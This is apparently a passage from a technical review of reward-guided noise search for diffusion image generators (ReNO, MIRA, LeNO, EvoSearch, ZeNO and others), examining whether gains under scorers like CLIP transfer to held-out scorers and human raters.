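| DOODL, guided by CLIP | 0.261 → 0.289 | 33.4 → 38.5 | 52.4 → 51.6 | 63.4 → 64.6 |
| ReNO, guided by CLIP | 0.362 → 0.483 | 60.4 → 70.1 | 48.5 → 66.9 | 61.8 → 79.6 |
| ReNO, guided by all four | 0.362 → 0.437 | 60.4 → 82.1 | 48.5 → 77.4 | 61.8 → 82.8 |

The CLIP-only version of ReNO reached the highest CLIP score, 0.483, but its pictures matched the prompts less well than those from the version that combined scorers, which had a CLIP score of 0.437. Part of the extra CLIP score evidently did not carry over into better prompt matching. The CLIP-only pictures still improved a good deal, so CLIP was a usable guide for 50 updates on this generator. DOODL's small gains may be due to its different generator as well as its method.

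Eyring and colleagues also recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk and used Parti-Prompts, a set of more than 1,600 prompts. Raters preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo in 77% of comparisons, and to SDXL, a larger model that takes 50 steps, in more than 60%. When ReNO was used with HyperSDXL, a stronger one-step generator, raters preferred the results to Stable Diffusion 3's in 54% of comparisons. Eyring and colleagues warn that Mechanical Turk ratings can be noisy, but 77% is well above an even split.

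### Does combining scorers help, or only use up the judges?

When CLIP, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward all guide the search, none of them can serve as a held-out scorer. Three of the four also derive from CLIP. Evidence for combining them therefore has to come from human raters and unrelated tests.

With ReNO, SD-Turbo's score rose from 0.49 to 0.62 on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check for the requested objects. Its counting score rose from 0.38 to 0.60. Together with the user study, these results make it very likely that the search improved the pictures. But the tests compared the combined scorers with no search, so they don't show whether ImageReward alone would have done as well.

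The Gaussian example in the first section suggests that combining scorers should improve the pictures somewhat, but that scorers with correlated errors add less than the same number of independent ones. In that example, picking the best of 100 pictures with one scorer of error variance 1 gave a quality gain of 1.77. Averaging four such scorers, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, reduces the error variance to 0.625 and raises the gain to 1.97. If the errors were uncorrelated, the gain would be 2.24. This is consistent with the small improvement in the matching scores when all four scorers are used instead of ImageReward alone.

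### Pushing one score until another falls

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that checking the noise is not enough, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different picture. They prove for a simple linear process that the distance between two noises puts no general limit on the distance between the resulting distributions of pictures. The proof does not show how sensitive Stable Diffusion is, and a different picture is not necessarily a bad one, but it is a reason to examine the denoising itself.

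Their method, MIRA, subtracts this penalty from the reward:

β × Σ σ_t² (‖s(x_t | z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z)‖²).

Here z₀ is the original noise, σ_t² is the variance at step t, and s is the diffusion model's estimate of the direction towards more probable pictures. The penalty approximates an upper limit on how far the distribution of pictures has moved from the original. But it compares only the sizes of the estimates, so it can be close to zero even when their directions differ.

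For prompts naming 45 animals, Zhai and colleagues used the aesthetic predictor as the guide and CLIPScore as a held-out scorer. They ran DNO with its noise penalty on. DyMO, another noise search, first optimises for the match with the prompt, using the diffusion model's attention, and later for preference scores.

| Method | Aesthetic score (guide) | CLIPScore (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 random noises | 6.044 | 24.070 |
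| DyMO | 5.720 | 25.397 |
| DNO | 9.044 | 22.959 |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 25.964 |

DNO had by far the highest aesthetic score and the lowest CLIPScore. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", its picture did not show a fly. The table has no row for unmodified Stable Diffusion, so it doesn't show how much of the CLIPScore difference comes from DNO lowering the score. The trade-off is clearer in a run that used image darkness as the reward, where weakening MIRA's penalty raised the reward and lowered CLIPScore. Stopping the search earlier would have given a higher CLIPScore.

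The aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore probably used the same ViT-L/14 image encoder here. This might have let both scores rise together, but they still diverged. CLIPScore can therefore be a useful warning sign when another scorer guides the search, even a related one.

Zhai and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers which picture they would rather receive, using no more than 50 images. With the aesthetic scorer as the guide, the volunteers chose MIRA's picture over DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons, even though DNO's pictures scored highly. MIRA's lead was much smaller with HPSv2 as the guide and different generators. It won 55.8% of comparisons against DNO on SDXL and 63.4% against ReNO on SDXL-Turbo.

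MIRA may have won partly because it changed the pictures little. Unmodified Stable Diffusion had an aesthetic score of 5.367, so MIRA gained only 0.28, less than the gain from choosing the best of 50 random noises. GPT-4o preferred MIRA to unmodified Stable Diffusion for 27 of the 45 animals, and preferred DNO to unmodified Stable Diffusion for 19. Neither result is clearly different from chance. GPT-4o also had instructions to avoid vivid colours and strong sharpening, which are typical of DNO's pictures.

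### Learning the correction in advance

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, replace the search for each picture with a trained network. Their method, LeNO, takes the prompt and the random noise and predicts a correction a. The new noise is

z′ = ‖z‖ × (z + a) / ‖z + a‖,

which has exactly the same length as the old one. During training, the program tries 32 corrections around the network's current prediction and uses their scores to improve it. LeNO therefore needs no gradient from the scorer or the image generator, and a finished picture requires only one correction.

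Fixing the noise's length does not preserve its distribution, so Kim and colleagues also penalise large corrections. With ImageReward as the guide, the gain was 0.250 with a weak penalty, 0.189 with none and 0.011 with a strong one. The uncertainty was around 0.1 for the first two, so the weak penalty may not be better than none.

They trained a separate correction for each of three scorers on SDXL-Turbo, then scored the results with all three. Each row below is for a different scorer used in training, and the brackets show the change from the unmodified generator.

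| Guide | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.117 | 21.861 | 0.971 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.180 (+0.062) | 21.973 (+0.112) | 1.030 (+0.059) |
| PickScore | 6.169 (+0.051) | 22.331 (+0.470) | 1.131 (+0.160) |
| ImageReward | 6.156 (+0.038) | 21.909 (+0.048) | 1.198 (+0.227) |

Every held-out score rose, but by very different amounts. Guiding with PickScore raised ImageReward by 70% as much as guiding with ImageReward itself, while guiding with ImageReward raised PickScore by only 10% as much as guiding with PickScore itself. A test with one guide and one held-out scorer could therefore make transfer look strong or weak, depending on which scorer was the guide.

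The gains were also small. LeNO raised the aesthetic score by 0.06, compared with more than three points for DNO, so its images stayed much closer to ordinary pictures. Kim and colleagues raised all three rewards further by choosing the best of 50 corrected noises, but they tested transfer only for single corrections.

Kim and colleagues used GenEval as the held-out test for a version guided by ReNO's four scorers. On SANA-Sprint, another one-step generator, the average score rose from 0.67 to 0.70. The score for two objects rose from 0.68 to 0.74 and counting from 0.60 to 0.66, but colours stayed at 0.85 and position hardly changed (0.40 to 0.41). HyperNoise, a similar method that does use the scorers' gradients, reached an average of 0.71. They report no human ratings, so it is uncertain whether people would notice improvements of this size.

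## Searching diffusion noise without gradients

Most of the noise searches in the previous section followed the scorer's gradient back through the generator. A gradient-free search needs less memory and works with scorers that have no gradient, such as a program that counts objects. Few papers on gradient-free searches test whether they also resist adversarial textures.

### The best of 96 pictures

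Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared three such searches in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. Random search, often called best-of-N, draws N independent noises, makes a picture from each and keeps the highest-scoring one. Zero-order search starts from one noise, tries a few others at a fixed distance from it, moves to the best and repeats. Search over paths adds fresh noise to half-finished pictures, denoises them a little further and keeps the best.

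The generator was FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, and the prompts were the 200 in DrawBench, a set of varied and often difficult requests. Each search could run the generator 2,880 times. A picture takes 30 runs, so random search chose among 96 pictures. The guide was the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, ImageReward or a combination that averaged each picture's rank on the three. Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the winners out of 100 for accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, consistency and emotional effect. These are the results for random search:

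| Guiding scorer | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Combination | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

The CLIP-guided search raised the average cosine similarity from about 0.28 to 0.33, and its images stayed in the range where the score has a known meaning. ReNO's CLIP-only search gained almost three times as much, though with a different CLIP model.

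Gemini preferred the selected pictures whichever scorer chose them. In Ma and colleagues' test of the combination, searching 64 candidates raised Gemini's grade for originality by 7.8 points, emotional effect by 5.4, accuracy to the prompt by 4.5 and visual quality by only 0.6. It did not raise the grade for consistency. They did not test human raters, who may be less impressed. Kirstain and colleagues' raters, who judged pictures from an older generator, liked CLIP's selections hardly more than unselected pictures.

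T2I-CompBench is a more independent test because the object detector UniDet scores its counting and spatial categories. With 64 candidates per picture, CLIP guidance raised counting from 0.617 to 0.646 and spatial relations from 0.243 to 0.299. ImageReward raised them to 0.679 and 0.315. Across all six categories, CLIP's improvements were 47% to 77% as large as ImageReward's, though Ma and colleagues call them marginal. ImageReward shares BLIP with the benchmark's other tests, but it also led in the two categories scored by UniDet, so that overlap doesn't fully explain its advantage. Selecting by the aesthetic predictor lowered five of the six scores.

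### Why CLIP score and aesthetic score pull apart

In the DrawBench results, selecting by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score, and selecting by the aesthetic predictor lowered CLIPScore. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, meaning that the search exploits the biases of its scorer. They suggest that the aesthetic predictor gives high scores to stylised pictures that stray from the prompt, while CLIP gives high scores to pictures that match the text but look worse. But they point out that the drops in score are only about 2%, and that the search leaves FLUX unchanged, so the selected pictures are still ordinary FLUX pictures.

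A weak negative correlation would produce losses of this size without CLIP being fooled at all. Suppose that two scores, A and B, are jointly normal across the pictures FLUX makes for a prompt, with correlation ρ. Picking the highest A out of 96 raises A by about 2.5 standard deviations and B by 2.5ρ. Picking by B directly would raise B by the full 2.5. So

ρ = (change in B when A guides) / (change in B when B guides),

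and exchanging A and B should give the same number. The DrawBench table gives these values:

| Scores A and B | ρ from the change in B | ρ from the change in A |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore and aesthetic score | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Aesthetic score and ImageReward | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CLIPScore and ImageReward | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The two estimates agree closely for the first two pairs. Rounding could explain most of the gap in the third, since CLIPScore has only two decimal places. The pattern fits ordinary selection, and "hacking" seems a strong word for it. CLIPScore and the aesthetic score diverged even though both came from a ViT-L CLIP model here.

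Heavier selection did more visible harm in another experiment, where a classifier built on CLIP or DINO chose among generated pictures of ImageNet categories. As the number of candidates grew, the inception score kept rising, but FID got worse beyond a certain point. The pictures became more recognisable but less varied.

Ma and colleagues expected the two local searches to reduce this problem by staying close to where they started, and on ImageNet they did to some extent. On DrawBench, though, both got lower grades from Gemini than random search, whichever guide was used. With the combination, for example, zero-order search scored 87.25 and search over paths 86.84. Staying close to the start seems to have limited improvement on DrawBench more than it prevented exploitation.

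### EvoSearch

He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, introduced EvoSearch, which evolves both the starting noise and half-finished pictures. One of their settings for Stable Diffusion 2.1 works like this:

1. Draw 46 random noises, turn each into a finished picture in 50 steps and score the pictures.
2. Keep a few of the best noises unchanged. Choose the other parents by tournament: take a few candidates at random, pick the one with the highest score, and repeat.
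3. Mutate those parents to complete a new set of 46 noises, and score their finished pictures.
4. Return to the states that the pictures had reached after 10 steps. Select parents among these in the same way and mutate them, giving 60 new states.
5. Denoise these for the remaining 40 steps and score the results.

The whole search takes as much computation as making 140 pictures from scratch. Step 4 saves some work because the program reuses stored half-finished states instead of repeating the first 10 denoising steps.

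The mutation of a starting noise x is

x′ = √(1 − β²) × x + β × ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and β is 0.3. The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so a child has the same variance as ordinary noise if its parent does. It also has a correlation of about 0.95 with its parent, so the two pictures tend to be similar. A half-finished picture is no longer Gaussian noise, and the mutation there is x′ = x + σε, where σ is the amount of noise that the sampler itself would add at that step. This formula doesn't shrink the parent, so the child is slightly noisier.

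EvoSearch scores only finished pictures. Many other methods estimate the finished picture from a half-finished one, which takes less compute but gives the scorer a less accurate image.

He et al. tested EvoSearch on the DrawBench prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1-dev, using CLIPScore or ImageReward as the guide. They compared it with best-of-N and with particle sampling, which repeatedly copies the most promising half-finished pictures and drops the others.

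When CLIPScore guided the search, the held-out scorers were ImageReward, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor, of which only ImageReward does not derive from CLIP. He and colleagues report that EvoSearch generalised to these scorers better than its rivals, but they present the results as curves and don't state the size of any change. They acknowledge that the aesthetic score got worse, which is the same trade-off as in Ma and colleagues' results. It fell less than with particle sampling, but that is a weak kind of generalisation.

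They attribute EvoSearch's resistance to exploitation to the variety of its pictures. Across 10 prompts with 10 pictures each, the average distance between the pictures' CLIP features was 1.34, compared with 0.94 for particle sampling and 0.62 for best-of-N. But varied pictures can all have inflated scores, and this measure of variety also relies on CLIP.

The paper does give held-out figures for video, where a model called VideoReward guided the search. With the generator Wan 1.3B, the average over six categories rose from 46.6 to 48.7, but the score for realistic physics fell from 64.4 to 57.5. With HunyuanVideo, the physics score rose from 56.1 to 61.5. Professional annotators also preferred EvoSearch's videos to those of the rival search methods. No one rated the still pictures, so the human evidence doesn't cover guidance by CLIP.

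The EvoSearch paper's best-known claim is that its method lets Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has 865 million parameters, surpass GPT-4o. The paper supports this with selected examples and with scores from the same model that guided the search. Stable Diffusion passed GPT-4o's score with fewer than 5,000 generator runs, the computation needed to make about 100 pictures, but GPT-4o's pictures had not been selected using that model's scores.

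The Gaussian example in the first section shows how misleading this can be. The best of 100 pictures had an average score of 3.55 but an average true quality of only 1.77. On average, it would outscore pictures from a much better generator whose average quality was 3. EvoSearch may well have improved Stable Diffusion's pictures, but a comparison with GPT-4o needs human raters or a scorer that wasn't used in the search.

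### Searches judged only by their own guide

Three later papers report higher scores but leave the question of transfer almost untouched.

In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025), Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues ran 15 rounds of 16 pictures for each prompt. Their most successful method was CoSyNE, a genetic algorithm. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench, CoSyNE's best picture had an average CLIP score of 0.388, compared with 0.371 for the best of as many random pictures. The median picture in the best population improved more, from 0.329 to 0.365, so evolution helped more with finding many good pictures than with finding one.

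Jajal and colleagues report CLIP, ImageReward and HPSv2 scores, but each only for searches that targeted it, so there are no held-out results. They also report that CoSyNE beat DNO, the gradient search from the previous section. But DNO ran on one picture at a time for only 15 steps, and its CLIP score of 0.262 was below even the random median. They acknowledge that gradient methods do better given enough time.

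Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, also searched the noise that the sampler adds at every step. At each step, their program runs 20 rounds of four candidates. Each candidate is new noise with probability 0.4 and otherwise a neighbour of the current best. The program scores an estimate of the finished picture for each candidate and moves to the best one.

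On Stable Diffusion 1.5 this raised the CLIP score from 0.246 to 0.297, compared with 0.267 for the best of four pictures. The prompts were mostly names of ImageNet categories. There was again no held-out scorer or human study. Ramesh and Mardani noticed that CLIP guidance tended to emphasise the subject's distinctive features, such as the curved beak of a kākāpō or the reddish nose of a red wolf. If that is right, part of the gain came from features people can see, though a picture can also exaggerate them.

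*Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZeNO, a method for searching the starting noise of one-step generators. At each of 200 steps, ZeNO tries 16 small variations of the current noise and moves towards those that scored above average. On SDXL-Turbo it raised PickScore from 21.65 to 23.43. Simply selecting the best picture from the same number of samples (Best-of-N) reached 23.08, four-fifths of ZeNO's improvement.

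Another test guided the search with GenEval's object detector, which has no usable gradient. ZeNO raised SDXL-Turbo's counting score from 0.513 to 0.963, and best-of-N raised it to 0.925. On object position, best-of-N scored much higher than ZeNO (0.900 against 0.680) because ZeNO depends heavily on the noise it starts from. These gains are very large, but the same detector was used to select and score the images. The main results include no held-out scores or human ratings, and CLIP was not among the guides. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) reports that ZeNOVA, a later gradient-free method, achieves higher rewards than earlier ones while keeping the noise closer to the kind the generator was trained on.

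### What a missing gradient changes

"Gradient-free" describes how these programs get their direction, and several of them still estimate a gradient. ZeNO moves the noise along

u = (1/N) × Σ (r_n − r̄) × ε_n,

where ε_n is the nth random variation, r_n is the score of its picture and r̄ is the average score. Variations that helped count positively and those that hurt count negatively. Kim and colleagues explain in the LeNO paper that an average of this kind estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the score.

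The estimate is very rough because it is a mixture of N random directions in a space of d dimensions. The cosine between such a mixture and the true gradient is typically no more than about √(N/d). With 16 variations and the 16,384 numbers in the noise for a 512 × 512 Stable Diffusion picture, that is 0.03. Over 200 rounds the program tries 3,200 directions, which would allow a cosine of up to 0.44 if the gradient stayed the same. But the gradient changes as the noise changes, so the search estimates it less accurately than that.

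Using only scores slows the search towards an adversarial texture, which needs thousands of small changes in the right directions, but the search could still reach one. CMA-ES also used only scores, and it produced its fooling images after about 558,000 of them.

ZeNO's smoothing may give some protection against high scores that depend on one exact noise. Each of its variations changes a typical number in the noise by about 0.1, so such a score mostly disappears from the average. FuseDream's AugCLIP relied on the same principle but altered the picture instead of the noise. Neither method protects against high scores caused by large letters in the picture.

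Searches without gradients have exploited simple scorers quickly. When Jajal and colleagues used small JPEG files as the goal, one of their methods reached an average of 18.3 kB with only 240 pictures per prompt, while random search got no lower than 66.9 kB. Many of the pictures were plain or nearly one colour and ignored the prompt.

That search adjusted a rotation of the noise, so the noise kept its normal length. But a rotation can turn a noise vector into any other vector of the same length, including one with a strong pattern like Tang and colleagues' repeated numbers.

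Ramesh and Mardani's search similarly produced completely white pictures when it aimed for brightness with large steps. They say this happened only with goals that ignore the prompt, and that smaller steps prevent it. They also argue that using no gradients keeps their methods from collapsing onto a few kinds of picture, but this is hard to reconcile with the white pictures.

Kim and colleagues give a different argument against gradients in the ZeNO paper, saying they can reflect "spurious local sensitivities". In a two-dimensional example with three peaks, ZeNO distributed its samples almost exactly as intended, while a gradient search tended to stop at nearby peaks with lower rewards. This is evidence that gradient searches can get stuck, but not that they fool a scorer. The paper's image results don't show that gradients are generally harmful either. One gradient method, ORIGEN, left SDXL-Turbo's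 PickScore slightly below its starting value, but another, Ψ-Sampler, reached 23.35, almost the same as ZeNO.

Ma and colleagues also compared the two approaches on ImageNet, with a DINO classifier as the guide. The gradient search improved faster at first but had no clear lead once both had used a lot of computing. None of these papers uses an unrelated judge to compare images from gradient and gradient-free searches that reached the same CLIP score on the same generator. A claim that avoiding gradients offers protection would need that comparison.

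### Why CLIP's selections transfer here

Ma and colleagues' results are the best evidence in this group that raising CLIP scores can also raise scores from other judges. Searching without gradients is only one possible reason for this.

FLUX generates a competent picture from the prompt before CLIP scores anything, and best-of-N only chooses among such pictures. If FLUX made an adversarial texture once in a million pictures, only about 1 in 10,000 searches of 96 pictures would contain one. The CMA-ES search had no such generator, only a decoder that did not receive the prompt. The generator also limits how much a search can gain. In Jajal and colleagues' tests on a second set of prompts, CoSyNE improved on random search by 0.016 in CLIP score with Stable Diffusion 1.5 but by only 0.004 with a version of PixArt-α.

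The small number of scorings matters less for best-of-N than for searches that build on earlier results. Even with 10,000 candidates, best-of-N would still select from the generator's ordinary pictures, but an evolutionary search can use additional scorings to reach noises that random sampling would almost never produce. The JPEG and brightness results suggest that conditioning a generator on the prompt gives little protection once a search reaches such noises. Nobody has yet run a CLIP-guided search of this kind on FLUX for hundreds of thousands of pictures, so the effect of a strong generator can't yet be separated from the effect of a short search.

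Gains could appear to transfer better than they do if the scorers used to test the images are related to the one that guided the search. This remains a serious possibility for EvoSearch's unseen metrics. It is a poor explanation for Ma and colleagues' results, because UniDet detects objects and does not compare images with captions as CLIP does. UniDet detected the requested numbers and positions of objects more often in the images selected using CLIP.
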